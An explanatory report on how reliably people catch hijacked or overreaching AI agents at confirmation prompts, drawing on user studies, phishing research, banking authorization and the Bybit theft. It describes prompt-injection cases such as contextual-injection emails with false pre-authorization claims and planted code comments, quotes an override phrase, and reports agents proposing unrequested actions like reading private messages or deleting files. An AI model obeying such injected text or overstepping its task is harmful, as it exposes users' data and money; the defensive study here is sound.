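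The groups may not have done equally hard tasks either. The researchers say they chose each person's set of scenarios at random, but also that they gave the set with medical and coding scenarios to people with a relevant background. Professionals still did worse within the coding scenarios. When an agent recommended a malicious software package with a name resembling a real one, none of them noticed, compared with 8.1% of the others. When planted comments skewed the agent's assessment of a candidate's code, 9.1% of professionals and 13.5% of the others noticed. But these percentages fit groups of roughly 22 professionals and 37 others, so the difference in each scenario is only three people. The experiment gives good reason to doubt that technical people are safe, but little reason to think they do worse than others.

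Warnings could also backfire. Participants who saw the reminder or the alert and still missed the attack often said that they trusted AI agents more afterwards. One said the alert "improved my overall sense of safety". Participants who missed the attacks also rated the experience as more pleasant with the alert (4.6 out of 5) than with the notice (4.1), while ratings from those who noticed barely changed. If a system appears to be watching for danger and nothing seems to go wrong, it's natural to conclude that the system works.

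The researchers also recommend simulated attacks as training, because over 90% of the people who noticed an attack with the reminder or the alert said they would be more careful in future. They said this minutes after the experience, when they had just learned what the study was about, and nobody tested whether they caught more attacks later. Answers from before the experiment are another reason for caution, since most participants had said that they often check an AI system's work, but those who said so were no more likely to notice an attack than those who didn't.

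### Noticing afterwards is not rejecting

None of these figures is a detection rate, because participants never had to approve or deny anything the attacker wanted. In most scenarios the attack only changed the agent's output, such as a letter, a score or a recommendation, and no product would ask for confirmation before showing a user an answer. The 8.6% figure and the 13.6% of dangerous commands that Anthropic's testers blocked measure different things, so neither is evidence for the other, even though they are close.

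A confirmation prompt would have added nothing for the résumé, but it might have helped with the email attack. Before the agent sent the reply, the prompt could have shown the recipient and the personal details in the text, which is far more than the participant saw afterwards.

Counting "unsure" as noticing makes the rates higher than a stricter rule would. Every task included an attack, so we don't know how often people would have said "yes" or "unsure" about an uncompromised agent's work. Agents often do slightly odd things, and asking people whether they noticed anything unusual encourages them to think of one. If 5% would have given these answers about clean output, sensitivity (d′) in the notice group was only about 0.3; if 2% would have, it was about 0.7.

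It's also unclear when people answered the questions. The researchers describe them as part of a survey after all three tasks, but they also list noticing among the things they measured during the tasks, and the questionnaire has a separate part for each scenario. In the part about cover letters, the question about anything unusual comes shortly before one that reveals the manipulation. If people filled in each part right after its task, they knew during later tasks that somebody might have tampered with the agent, and the rate for unsuspecting users would be lower than 8.6%. If they answered everything at the end, some may have noticed something odd and forgotten it.

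### Delegating a task or judging a message

The researchers argue that people approach an agent in a different frame of mind than they do a suspicious email. A phishing message arrives uninvited, and its recipient can ask whether they were expecting it, whether they know the sender and why a bank would write like that. With an agent, the user has asked for the answer and is waiting for it, and it comes from a tool they chose, in its usual style. The agent may also pass on the attacker's message in its own words, which removes most of the clues that can give away a phishing email, such as clumsy phrasing or a strange address.

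Unlike most recipients of phishing emails, an agent's user can compare the result with their own request. How much that helps depends on the attack. A user who asked for one product and finds two in the shopping cart can see the problem at once. But if the user asked for the best candidate and the agent names one, the user can't see that the answer is corrupted, because it has the same form as an honest one. The case of a bookkeeper who asked for a summary and sees an outgoing email falls between these two.

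### Supervising an agent on manipulative web pages

In an experiment with shopping and subscription websites, people used their own goals as a check on the agent's work. *Dark Patterns Meet GUI Agents* (Tang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) studied 16 "dark patterns", which are designs that push users into choices they wouldn't otherwise make, such as a pre-ticked box agreeing to share their data. These designs were against the user's interests, and the person watching the agent had to notice them, though the pages contained no injected instructions.

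Each of the 22 participants did eight tasks alone and supervised OpenAI's Operator, an agent that controls a web browser, on the other eight. To save time, participants watched recordings of the agent and could pause them. Letting a recording run counted as approval, and skipping the task counted as disagreement.

On average, people avoided the manipulation in 72% of cases when working alone and in 85% when supervising an agent. Tang and colleagues write that supervision helped in 14 of the 16 tasks, but their figures show improvement in only ten. In four tasks, everyone avoided the manipulation whether working alone or supervising, and in the other two, supervisors did worse. In one of those two, a product was advertised as a popular purchase. Everyone working alone avoided the manipulation, but one supervisor apparently overruled the agent's sound choice in favor of the popular item.

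Much of the improvement may have come from Operator itself. In an earlier phase of the study, Operator had worked through the same tasks unsupervised. It avoided the manipulation in 11 of them and stopped to ask the user in the other five. If it behaved the same way in the recordings, a supervisor could succeed in those 11 tasks just by letting the video run. The other five say more about human judgment, and they are also the closest to a confirmation prompt:

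| What the page did | Avoided alone | Avoided when supervising |
|---|---|---|
| Ticked a box to share personal data | 33.3% | 80.0% |
| Worded a data-sharing choice confusingly | 45.5% | 81.8% |
| Made data sharing a condition of subscribing | 25.0% | 50.0% |
| Put the data-sharing clause deep in the terms | 20.0% | 33.3% |
| Demanded registration before commenting | 40.0% | 25.0% |

The average for these five tasks rises from 33% to 54%. Supervisors were good at noticing a problem when it was a box on the screen, but bad at noticing a clause they would have had to scroll down to read. The percentages for single tasks are very rough because each is based on only about 11 people.

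In the last three tasks in the table, the only way to avoid the manipulation was to give up on the task, which is easier for someone watching a video than for someone who has agreed to complete it. Participants often stopped the agent because it had done something they didn't expect, such as accepting terms and conditions without scrolling through them, rather than because they had recognized a trick. This habit would probably raise the false-alarm rate, but that couldn't be measured in this study because every website contained a dark pattern.

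Participants were asked afterwards whether the website had tried to push or trick them. They said no in 66% of the tasks where they supervised the agent and 59% of those they did alone. This small difference could be due to chance, but the interviews also suggest that people notice less when supervising an agent. Several people said they had looked only at the product the agent picked, or at the one browser tab it opened. One accepted the agent's choice of trash bags, then went back to the page, saw that the bags might be smaller and said they wouldn't have chosen them. Another said of the alternatives, "I did not even see other ones." Tang and colleagues call this narrow focus attentional tunneling.

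The display made corrupted work even harder to notice. It showed the agent's plan in one panel and its actions in another, and eight participants described switching back and forth and missing steps. Thirteen had to guess why the agent had done something. One assumed it had bought the cheapest product but wasn't sure. A confirmation prompt probably narrows attention even more, since it shows a single action without the alternatives.

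People did much better when the result plainly differed from what they wanted. One shopping site added an extra item to the cart during checkout. Seven in ten people working alone noticed and removed it, and everyone who supervised the agent, Operator, avoided it, although Operator had also handled this case without help.

### Checking the wrong thing

Some users don't check an agent's work carefully, but many others do check it, in ways that couldn't reveal the fault. In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) observed this with ordinary programming errors. They gave 36 people six short Python tasks and a coding agent to write the code. In two of the tasks, the code contained a silent defect, meaning it was wrong but passed the automatic checks. The instructions warned all participants that these checks covered only basic functions.

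In one task, the agent's code was supposed to add up a customer's charges and subtract refunds, but it ignored the refunds. Rerunning the supplied example wouldn't reveal the error, nor would a test with a canceled charge. A test with a charge followed by an equal refund would reveal it, because the balance should then be zero.

Participants did some extra checking in 65 of 71 attempts at tasks with a silent defect. They tested something specific to the task in 40 attempts, and in 35 of those the test produced evidence of the defect. In five cases the evidence was on the screen but the participant didn't understand it. Participants fixed 28 of the 71 defects, or 39%. They spent nearly 11 minutes on a task when they succeeded and about six when they failed, but they were almost equally confident in both cases. In 34 of the 43 failures, they rated their confidence 4 or 5 out of 5.

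People can be just as confident with agents that look things up on the web. In *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues (2026) ran three studies with 12 people each. They designed a new display that listed the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. It helped people find errors faster but hardly improved their accuracy, and when they missed an error, they were more confident that the agent was right. People who accepted a wrong answer often explained that the agent's process was reasonable. In one session, the agent's log listed three items in a shopping cart that held only two, and the participant believed the log. An attacker who controls the agent can presumably make it produce a reasonable-looking log too.

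Skill did help with the programming errors. Beginners fixed 17% of the silent defects, intermediate programmers 39% and advanced programmers 57%, though there were only six beginners and seven advanced programmers. This is consistent with technical professionals doing poorly against attacked agents. Finding a mistake about refunds takes programming skill, but a programmer who reads a package recommendation may never think to ask who wrote the guide the agent took it from.

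Experience also helped, at least over the course of an hour. Dissanayake and colleagues showed participants how they had done on the first three tasks, and the share of silent defects they fixed then rose from 28% to 51%. In the second half, participants chose better tests and understood the results better, though they didn't check more often. This is stronger evidence than a promise to be careful, because it is based on what people did. However, they were doing the same kind of task in the same session, and some had begun to suspect a trap.

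The effect of seeing the agent fail may wear off quickly. Participants fixed 12 of 24 silent defects that came right after a task in which the code had visibly failed, but only 1 of 11 when a single task with correct code came in between. Those 11 attempts came from only six people, so the size of the drop is very uncertain.

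## What gets approved when the unwanted action looks routine?

Suppose the bookkeeper had asked her agent to email the vendor list to the firm's accountant. A line planted in an invoice makes the agent use a different address, but the rest of the confirmation prompt matches her request. An outgoing email no longer looks suspicious, because she asked for one. To catch the attack, she has to compare the address with the one she meant. If she relied on the agent to look up the address, she may not know the right one.

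A command to wipe a disk is wrong in almost any task, so a reviewer can often reject it without remembering the task. But whether an agent should send a file or pay a bill depends on what the user authorized, and the request looks the same either way. This is partly why familiar script names misled so many players of the browser game. Phishing emails are similarly harder to spot when they fit the recipient's work.

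### One clause in an email

Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian (2026), in *AI Agents May Always Fall for Prompt Injections*, tested how much a message's wording reveals about whether it is an injection. They built 4,200 pairs of work emails to a person with an AI email assistant, and the emails in each pair differed by only one clause. In one pair, someone in the contracts department sends a draft supplier agreement. In one version, the sender claims that, under company rules, the assistant "has been pre-authorized to send acknowledgment emails". In the other, the sender says only that an automated reply would be fine. The first version is a contextual injection, which states a false circumstance that would make the action proper if it were true and contains no strange orders.

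Two Meta classifiers that scan text for signs of prompt injection barely separated the two kinds of email. Given one random email of each kind, Prompt Guard rated the one with the false claim as more suspicious 43% of the time, and Prompt Guard 2 did so 59% of the time. Guessing would give 50%. In the bell-curve model, 59% corresponds to a sensitivity (d′) of about 0.3.

Meta trained these classifiers to find cruder phrases, such as "ignore all instructions", and none of the emails contained such phrases. A classifier trained on claims of prior approval could probably do much better on these pairs. But companies have policies about automatic replies, so it would also flag many honest emails, and it couldn't determine whether a particular claim was true.

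The user's request matters more than the email. Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian paired each email with two requests. In one, the user is heading into meetings and wants a summary of pending legal emails, so the assistant should send nothing. In the other, the user wants the assistant to confirm receipt of finalized contracts, so it should reply. Nobody could tell from the email alone which action is right.

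Llama 3.3 70B, the model Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian tested, often ignored this difference. It replied over 97% of the time when the user wanted a reply, but also about half the time when the user wanted only a summary (54.0% with the false claim and 49.8% without it), so the false claim added only about four percentage points. A version with extra training against prompt injection did worse, replying in more than 85% of the cases where it should have sent nothing. Llama 3.3 is old, and today's best models probably respect a narrow request more often. However, the researchers also ran an automated attacker that kept revising the false circumstances. It succeeded 96.7% of the time against an email assistant, while fixed attacks had succeeded less than 1% of the time against the same assistant.

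Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian explain these failures with contextual integrity, the philosopher Helen Nissenbaum's theory of privacy. It holds that whether sharing information is appropriate depends on the sender, the recipient, the person it concerns, the type of information, and the conditions under which it may be shared. For an agent's action, they take the sender to be whoever originated the request, and the conditions to be whatever the user delegated. Of these, the bookkeeper's prompt shows only the recipient and the file.

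Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian also argue, informally, that no fixed rule can stop every attack of this kind without blocking some legitimate actions. Suppose an email asks for a travel refund and says the head of the department has approved it. If that is true, the agent should go ahead. But an attacker can write the same sentence, and an agent that has only the email can't tell the two cases apart, so refusing all such requests would also block the legitimate ones.

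The argument applies to decisions based only on the available text, and a human reviewer often knows more than that. The bookkeeper knows whether she asked for an email, but not whether the department head approved a refund, unless she asks. A confirmation prompt can therefore work well against actions that conflict with the user's own request, but poorly against false claims about other people, which the user can't check from memory.

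### Eighteen actions in one day

Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian tested software. The best evidence on people comes from *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026), an experiment with 113 Americans who worked outside the software industry. Each supervised a simulated assistant through one scripted day, which included sorting an inbox, getting to the airport and finishing travel plans. The assistant proposed 18 actions. The day's stated goals required 11 of them, such as booking a $35 ride to the airport and replying to a dinner host. The other seven were overreach. The prompts described each action in plain language, with the data, recipient or amount involved, but didn't show whether the task required it.

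One group of 34 people approved or denied every action. They blocked 59.6% of the overreach and let 94.1% of the required actions through, a false-alarm rate of 5.9%. Pooling across people and actions gives a d′ of about 1.8 and a response bias (c) of about 0.7. They could tell the two kinds of action apart fairly well but leaned towards approving, and they took about eight seconds per decision.

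The average hides a large difference between one action and the rest:

| Overreach action | Approved by people asked about everything |
|---|---|
| Call the airport to confirm the flight | 88.2% |
| Add $12 travel insurance | 35.3% |
| Permanently delete an old work timesheet | 35.3% |
| Read recent bank transactions | 35.3% |
| Read private messages | 35.3% |
| Buy a $25 airport lounge pass | 32.4% |
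| Post publicly that the user is traveling | 20.6% |

People approved the call to the airport almost as often as they approved the required actions. Excluding that call, they blocked about 68% of the overreach. Each action got only 34 answers, so each of the 35.3% figures could plausibly be anywhere from about 21% to 52%, and the order of the middle rows means little. But people clearly approved the call more often than the other overreaching actions. It is also the action that best fits a day of travel, and it costs nothing, exposes little and sounds helpful.

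Approving the call may not have been a mistake. Yan counted an action as overreach if the assigned task didn't require it, but a traveler may be glad to have a call or insurance they didn't ask for. Someone who notices an unrequested purchase and decides to pay for it has recognized the overreach. The 40% of overreach that this group approved therefore includes some deliberate choices, so the share that people failed to recognize must be lower.

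Some approvals look more like lapses. Before the simulated day began, Yan asked participants about similar actions. One question described an assistant that decides to read private messages "which you didn't ask it to touch". In 56 cases, participants who later wrote their own permission rules had answered "never" to such a question and then saw the matching action in a prompt. They approved the action in 24 of these cases (43%). Yan notes that they may have reconsidered. But the earlier question stated that nobody had requested the action, and participants had to work that out for themselves when they saw the prompt. This difference could easily account for part of the change.

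Anthropic's testers blocked 13.6% of dangerous commands. Yan's participants did far better, but their task was easier. They only had to judge the assistant's actions, they read plain English instead of shell commands, and 39% of the actions they saw were overreach. Overreach is a much smaller share of the actions ordinary users see, and they probably expect it less.

No attacker took part either, and a competent one would propose actions more like the call to the airport than the public post. But participants, like Anthropic's testers, had nothing of their own at stake, and they may have remembered the goals Yan wrote for them less well than they would remember their own. For hijacked actions chosen to fit the task, 59.6% is still more likely too high than too low.

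### When the assistant asked less often

Yan gave the other participants fewer prompts. For a group of 44, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5 had judged each action in advance. It let eight required actions run without a prompt and referred the other ten to the participant. Those ten included all seven cases of overreach, so 70% of this group's prompts were for overreach. Yan also told this group that the assistant would ask when it was unsure whether an action fit the request, so every prompt was a mild warning.

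Having people judge only the actions the model referred to them didn't help. They approved 46.1% of the unrequested actions, compared with 40.3% in the group that judged every action, a difference small enough to be due to chance. They also took longer over each prompt, about 12 seconds. If the software had blocked everything the model referred, it would have stopped all seven unrequested actions, along with three that the task required. Seven hand-written actions are too few to show that the model is reliable.

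The last group, 35 people, wrote standing rules before the day began. For four categories (spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting something, and accessing private information), they chose whether the assistant should act automatically, ask first or never do it. This group blocked only 39.6% of the overreach, even though stating what they authorize before any particular request can sway them seems to address the central difficulty. After adjusting for the order of the actions, Yan estimates that they blocked 20.1 percentage points less than the people who judged everything (95% confidence interval 8.1 to 32.1). They also blocked 14.5 points less than the group with the model, though that difference was no longer statistically reliable after Yan corrected for multiple comparisons.

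Of the 140 rules, 114 (81.4%) were "ask", which left the decision to a later prompt, 16 were "never" and 10 were "allow". People who had written "ask" rules were prompted about 199 unrequested actions and approved 133 (66.8%). The "allow" rules let through another 15. So for nine in ten of the unrequested actions that went ahead in this group, a person had seen a prompt and approved the action.

| | Judged everything | Model referred doubtful actions | Wrote own rules |
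|---|---|---|---|
| Participants | 34 | 44 | 35 |
| Prompts per person | 18 | 10 | 10.9 |
| Overreach blocked | 59.6% | 53.9% | 39.6% |
| Approval of overreach shown in prompts | 40.3% | 46.1% | 66.8% |
| Approved the public travel post | 20.6% | 29.5% | 48.4% |
| Approved reading private messages | 35.3% | 43.2% | 73.9% |

"Ask" was a reasonable choice for most categories. Forbidding all spending would have blocked the ride to the airport, and the "never" rules did block 11 required actions. But both actions involving private information were overreach, so a "never" rule there wouldn't have blocked any required actions. Participants couldn't know that in advance, and 23 of the 35 chose "ask".

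It is much less clear why they then approved so much. Some of the difference comes from who saw the prompts. A person who forbade access to private information never had to judge a request for it, which left the more permissive people to answer. But that can't explain the whole difference, because even if we count every automatic block as a refusal, 60% of the overreaching actions went ahead in this group, compared with 40% among the people who judged everything. Perhaps people who had asked to be consulted felt that they had already been careful. Yan's experiment can't test this, and the groups are small enough that chance may have widened the gap.

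Another weakness is that only 16 of the 35 people in the rules group were randomly assigned to it. Yan recruited the rest for that group alone, to bring it closer in size to the other two. The result holds without them. In the original sample, the rules group blocked 25 percentage points less overreach than the people who judged everything (95% confidence interval, 9.8 to 40.2).

Participants reported a similarly high sense of control under all three designs, so a company that asked its users how much control they had would have found no reason to prefer one design over another.

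### The right payment to the wrong account

Yan's cases of overreach were all whole actions that nobody had requested. A hijacked agent can also carry out the requested action with one detail changed, as with the accountant's address. The closest evidence on such changes comes from banking and is nearly two decades old.

AlZomai, Alfayyadh and colleagues (2008), in *An Experimental Investigation of the Usability of Transaction Authorization*, studied a scheme in which banks text customers before making a transfer. The message contains the amount, the destination account and a code, which the customer has to copy into the bank's website to confirm. The scheme protects against malicious software on the customer's computer that changes the account number sent to the bank but still shows the customer the right one. The text message travels over the phone network and shows the account that will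 really get the money, so a customer who reads it can stop the theft.

The researchers built a simulated bank, asked people to play its customers, and altered some of the account numbers. Participants missed 21% of the attacks that changed many of the digits and 61% of those that changed only one digit out of eight, although both kinds sent the money to the wrong account. (The university's announcement, *Human error puts online banking security at risk* (2007), defines "many" as five or more digits, while *Display Security for Online Transactions* (Alzomai, Alfayyadh and Jøsang, 2010) describes it as half of them.)

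These figures would make sense if four in five customers check the number at all, and those who do compare about four of the eight digits. Those who check would catch almost every change to half the digits and about half of the changes to a single digit, giving detection rates of roughly 79% and 40% across all customers. Other explanations would fit two numbers equally well. But partial checking is a natural habit when a string is long and nearly always correct, and it works badly against someone who changes as few digits as possible.

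Other evidence also suggests that many customers don't check at all. *Betrugsschutz beim Online-Banking* (Rötting, Schmuntzsch and Paulisch, 2017) reports that 28% of participants in an online banking study at the Technical University of Berlin used the transaction code without checking the amount or the account number. Most of the same participants distrusted a phishing email, so they seem to have been warier of an uninvited message than of a transfer they had started themselves.

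The bank customers had two advantages over most users of agents. The confirmation showed the true destination, and they had an exact number to compare it with. Requests to agents are rarely so exact. "Pay the supplier's invoice" leaves the agent to find the account, and if an attacker has altered the invoice, the prompt will match it. To catch the change, the user would have to check an older record of the account or call the supplier.

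AlZomai and colleagues treated the obvious change as the realistic one, presumably because a thief can't easily open an account whose number differs from the intended one by a single digit. But anyone can register a web domain that differs by one letter from an accountant's and receive email there, so the 39% may be more relevant to agents that send email. People read names more easily than digits, which should help somewhat, but nobody has repeated the bank experiment with agents to measure how much.

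Software can do the comparison when there is an exact record of what the user intended. Alzomai and colleagues proposed that customers photograph the transfer on their computer screen and let the phone compare it with the text message. In 60 attempts by 12 people, a phone of the time converted the photograph into usable text 49 times. An agent's software could far more easily check a recipient against an address the user had typed, but only if the user had typed one.

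An attacker can also exploit the timing of a request instead of its appearance. Many companies confirm a login by sending a notification to the user's phone, which the user can approve or deny. *Usability and Security Analysis of the Compare-and-Confirm Method* (Jubur, Saxena and Reegu, 2025) describes an attack in which someone tries to log in right after the real user does. The user expects a notification, gets more than one and may approve them all. Each notification looks genuine, so the only sign of the attack is the extra one. People who supervise an agent also expect approval requests while it works, but they seldom know how many a task should produce.

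### The Bybit approvals

The theft from Bybit, a cryptocurrency exchange, shows that high stakes don't guarantee a careful check. On February 21, 2025, its chief executive, Ben Zhou, approved what looked like a routine transfer between two of the company's accounts. Two other executives also had to sign off, according to Oman Observer's *A $1.5 billion hack* (2025), a reprint of a New York Times article. Both did, and North Korean hackers took about $1.5 billion.

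Bybit kept the money in a wallet controlled by a program on the Ethereum blockchain, which released funds only after three people had signed. The signers used a website run by a company called Safe. *In-Depth Technical Analysis of the Bybit Hack* (Rivas, Santos and Sanz, 2025) explains how the hackers altered the website's code through a Safe developer's computer. The site worked normally for everyone except Bybit's signers. When a signer went to sign a transfer, the altered code still showed the intended transfer on the screen but sent different details to the device that produces the signature. It then put the original details back, so the next signer also saw an ordinary transfer. The signers had actually approved replacing the wallet's program with one that the hackers controlled.

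The signers had one chance to notice the altered transaction, when it reached their signing devices. A careful reader might have spotted it there. Zhou said in a livestream that he hadn't checked the details on his device, according to CertiK's *Bybit Incident Technical Analysis*. TechRepublic's *How North Korea Pulled Off the $1.5B Bybit Hack* reports that he described the request as "business as usual".

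Even if the Bybit signer had checked the request, he might not have caught the attack. The hackers had named their function "transfer", and most of the request was a long string of characters that people can't read. The most telling difference from the company's usual ether transfers was one field, set to 1 instead of 0. A signer who knew what the field meant could have seen that this was not a simple transfer. But Rivas and colleagues found that Bybit had legitimately signed a similar transaction with a 1 a few weeks earlier, so someone who compared the request with past ones could have accepted it. Only comparing it with the transfer they intended that day would have exposed the attack, and signers needed a display they could understand to do that.

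A single theft can't provide a detection rate. We know about these three approvals because they succeeded, and nobody has counted the attempts that signers at Bybit or elsewhere rejected. The deception was also more complete than most that an agent's user will face. The hackers had falsified the main screen, whereas a well-built confirmation prompt takes the recipient and the file from the action itself, though an attacker may sometimes be able to influence the prompt's text too. The bank study is a better guide to agents in this respect, because its text message was truthful.

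Bybit's reliance on several signers is relevant to agents. CSIS's *The ByBit Heist and the Future of U.S. Crypto Regulation* notes that the company required several approvals so that no single failure could lose the money. If each signer had a 60% chance of catching a bad request independently of the others, all three would miss it only about 6% of the time. But the signers relied on the same website and expected the same transfer, so their mistakes were not independent. If a firm asks a second employee to approve the bookkeeper's email, that employee will see the same plausible address and the same file. The second approval adds much more if the employee first gets the accountant's address from the firm's own records.

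## How accurately do people recognize phishing?

Phishing is the closest well-studied problem to hijacked confirmation prompts. An attacker sends a message, usually an email, to get the recipient to do something that helps the attacker, such as opening a malicious attachment or typing a password into a fake website. For two decades, researchers have measured how often this works, mostly with one of two study designs.

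In a laboratory or online study, participants judge whether each message or website in a mixed set is phishing or legitimate. The researchers know the right answers, so they can calculate both a detection rate and a false-alarm rate. In a field experiment, an employer or a research team sends simulated phishing emails to people's real inboxes. The main result is the click rate, which the *NIST Phish Scale User Guide* (Dawkins and Jacobs, 2023) defines as the number of people who clicked on a link or attachment divided by the number of recipients.

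People who don't click on a phishing email haven't necessarily recognized it. Rozema and Davis (2025), in *Anti-Phishing Training (Still) Does Not Work*, analyzed a test that sent one simulated phishing email to each of 12,511 employees at an American financial technology firm. 10.4% clicked and 9.6% reported the email to the security team, so about 80% or more did neither. Some of those people recognized the attack and deleted the email, while others never opened it or weren't interested. The share who recognized the attack could be anywhere from about 10% to about 90%. Even the click rate is uncertain, because security software that opens links automatically can be recorded as a person clicking. Nobody counted the legitimate emails that employees ignored out of suspicion, so the false-alarm rate is unknown.

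Laboratory studies avoid these problems but have others. Participants know they are looking for phishing, and often half or more of the messages they see are phishing, compared with less than 1% of the email people normally receive. Their accuracy is therefore probably higher than it would be during a normal working day.

### Accuracy in the laboratory

Dhamija, Tygar and Hearst (2006), in *Why Phishing Works*, showed 22 university students and staff a mix of real websites and working copies of phishing sites. Participants could click around each site as usual and had to say whether it was legitimate. On average, they judged 11.6 of 19 sites (61%) correctly. The results for each site show that they recognized 53% of the 12 fakes and wrongly rejected 25% of the seven real sites.

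Ten years later, Canfield, Fischhoff and Davis (2016), in *Quantifying Phishing Susceptibility for Detection and Behavior Decisions*, used signal detection theory, the source of d′ and c, to study how people judge emails. They described the first of their two experiments more fully in *Better Beware* (2019). In that experiment, 152 people recruited online checked the inbox of a fictional office worker. They first saw a cartoon about spotting phishing, then judged 19 phishing and 19 legitimate emails. They recognized 56% of the phishing emails and mistook 23% of the legitimate ones for phishing. Canfield, Davis and colleagues repeated the task with 98 people, mostly students and retirees, in *Replication* (2017), and got almost the same result.

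| | Participants | Items judged | Detection rate | False-alarm rate | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Websites, 2006 | 22 | 19 | 53% | 25% | 0.8 | 0.3 |
| Emails, 2016 | 152 | 38 | 56% | 23% | 0.9 | 0.3 |
| Emails, 2017 | 98 | 38 | 59% | 26% | 0.9 | 0.2 |

The last two columns follow from the average rates. Averaging each participant's own d′ would give slightly different figures.

The people who judged every action of Yan's simulated assistant had nearly the same detection rate as the participants who read Kelly Harmon's email, but about twice the sensitivity, because they rejected far fewer legitimate actions. One plausible reason is that they could compare each action with a list of the day's goals, whereas the email participants knew little about what Harmon was expecting. The two tasks also differ in many other ways that could explain the gap.

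The averages also depend heavily on which fakes the researchers chose. Only two of the 22 participants recognized a fake Bank of the West homepage whose address spelled "west" with two v's instead of a w. Many found the page's design convincing, and some reloaded it to watch an animated bear again. But 18 recognized a fake site that asked for a lot of personal data. Across the two email experiments, the share of people who recognized a given phishing email ranged from 15% to 85%.

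People also mistook legitimate sites for fake ones. Seventeen of the 22 participants misjudged a real page from the broker Etrade that had no graphics and another company's domain in its address. Players of the browser game made the same kind of mistake when they blocked harmless commands that looked alarming.

The five participants in the website study who looked only at the page and never at the address bar got the five lowest scores, between 6 and 9 out of 19. An attacker can copy everything on a bank's page but can't use the bank's address, so these participants relied on the part the attacker controlled. The bookkeeper would make a similar mistake if she judged an outgoing email by its subject line and didn't look closely at the recipient.

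### Judging a message and acting on it

Canfield and colleagues asked participants whether each email was phishing and what they would do with it. Participants could choose to click the link or open the attachment, reply, archive the email, delete it, report it as spam, or do something else. In a second experiment, each participant answered only one of the two questions.

People performed differently on the two tasks. They acted cautiously but remained vulnerable because they were not good at telling phishing emails from legitimate ones. Those who expected worse consequences were less willing to treat emails as legitimate. This is a sensible change in response bias, but it doesn't help people tell the emails apart.

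A person can delete a doubtful email without deciding whether it is phishing, and a sender with a real need will probably write again. A user facing a confirmation prompt has two options instead of six, and the cautious one holds up work the user wants done. People may therefore approve actions they have doubts about, even though they would delete a doubtful email. This contrast is an inference, because nobody in these experiments faced both kinds of decision.

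*Who Falls for Phish?* (Sheng and colleagues, 2010) reports on an online role-play with 1,001 people. Women and participants aged 18 to 25 were more likely than others to fall for phishing. Educational materials reduced participants' tendency to enter information into phishing pages by 40%, but some of the materials also made people slightly less likely to click on legitimate links. Part of those materials' benefit may have come from general caution, which is why researchers also need to measure how people treat legitimate messages.

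It is unclear whether skill at these tasks carries over to everyday life. The 98 participants in the 2017 replication had agreed to let researchers monitor their home computers. Their ability to tell phishing from legitimate email was unrelated to whether their computers had malicious software or had visited malicious websites. This is limited evidence against the laboratory task, because malicious files can arrive in many ways unrelated to email, and about 90% of the participants had at least one such file, which left few clean computers for comparison.

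### Click rates at work

*A meta-analysis of field experiments on phishing susceptibility* (Sommestad and Karlzén, 2019) combined the field experiments in 48 papers and found that people fell for the phishing 21% of the time on average. This average describes the typical experiment, but a company can't use it to predict how the next attack will go.

The same group's click rate can vary widely from one phishing email to the next. *User Context* (Greene, Steves and colleagues, 2018) describes several years of phishing exercises in one unit of about 70 people at the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). Click rates in the first 12 exercises ranged from 1.6% to 49.3%, although the staff changed little and knew their unit was taking part. Expert Insights' *Phishing Training Falls Short* reports a similar spread in a large trial of phishing training, where 1.8% of people fell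 for an email about an Outlook password and 30.8% for one about vacation policy.

To find out why click rates varied so much, Greene and colleagues surveyed staff after three more exercises in 2016. An email about an unpaid invoice got clicks from 15 of 73 people (20.5%), compared with 8 of 69 (11.6%) for one announcing a voicemail and 6 of 66 (9.1%) for an order confirmation. With so few clicks, differences this large would arise by chance about one time in eight, so the counts alone are weak evidence that the type of email mattered.

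People who opened the invoice often said they handled money at work. One thought of a missed payment on a contract, another had recently received a genuine email from a vendor about unpaid invoices, and a third had spoken to a new person in accounts payable the day before. Many who didn't open it had no purchasing authority and wondered why anyone would send them an invoice. They then looked at the email more closely, and several searched the staff directory for the sender, Jill Preston, who didn't exist. People who clicked tended to worry about what would happen if they ignored the email, while the others tended to worry about malware.

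People gave these accounts after they had clicked or not clicked, and may have been justifying what they did. Ten of the 15 people who opened the invoice answered the survey, but only 15 of the 58 who didn't open it did. The invoice also appeared to come from an internal address, which several clickers found reassuring, so its subject may not fully explain its higher click rate. Still, it makes sense that people don't doubt, and so don't check, an email that fits their work.

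### Rating how hard a phish is to spot

Experience with these exercises led NIST researchers to develop the Phish Scale, which rates how hard a phishing email is to recognize. The rating combines the number of visible cues with how well the email's premise fits the recipients' work.

The rater first counts cues from a list of 23 kinds, including spelling mistakes, a link that hides its true destination, a generic greeting, threats, and offers that are too good to be true. Each instance counts, so three spelling mistakes are three cues. One to eight cues are "few", nine to 14 are "some", and 15 or more are "many".

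For fit, which NIST calls premise alignment, the rater scores five elements as 0, 2, 4, 6 or 8:

1. how closely the email imitates a process at the workplace;
2. how relevant it is to the recipients' jobs;
3. how well it matches current events inside or outside the organization;
4. how much it makes people worry about not clicking;
5. how much training or warning they have had about such emails.

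The rating is the sum of the first four scores minus the fifth. A rating of 18 or more means strong fit, 11 to 17 medium, and 10 or less weak. The guide then gives a difficulty for each combination:

| | Strong fit | Medium fit | Weak fit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Few cues | Very difficult | Very difficult | Moderately difficult |
| Some cues | Very difficult | Moderately difficult | Moderately to least difficult |
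| Many cues | Moderately difficult | Moderately difficult | Least difficult |

Suppose the bookkeeper receives a fake invoice in the name of a real supplier at the end of the month. A rater might score it 8, 8, 4 and 6 on the first four elements and subtract 4 for training, which gives 22, a strong fit. If the email has only five cues, it is very difficult to spot. For a designer at the same firm, who never sees invoices, the scores might be 2, 0, 4 and 2, minus the same 4 for training, which gives 4. The same email is then only moderately difficult to spot.

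The scale's list of cues includes imitating a business process and posing as a colleague, so these tricks make an email count as easier to spot in the first half of the method, even though they make it count as harder in the second. Dawkins and Jacobs define cues to include features that entice people to click as well as those that give the email away. But a high cue count always lowers the difficulty rating, which seems wrong for features that succeed in enticing people.

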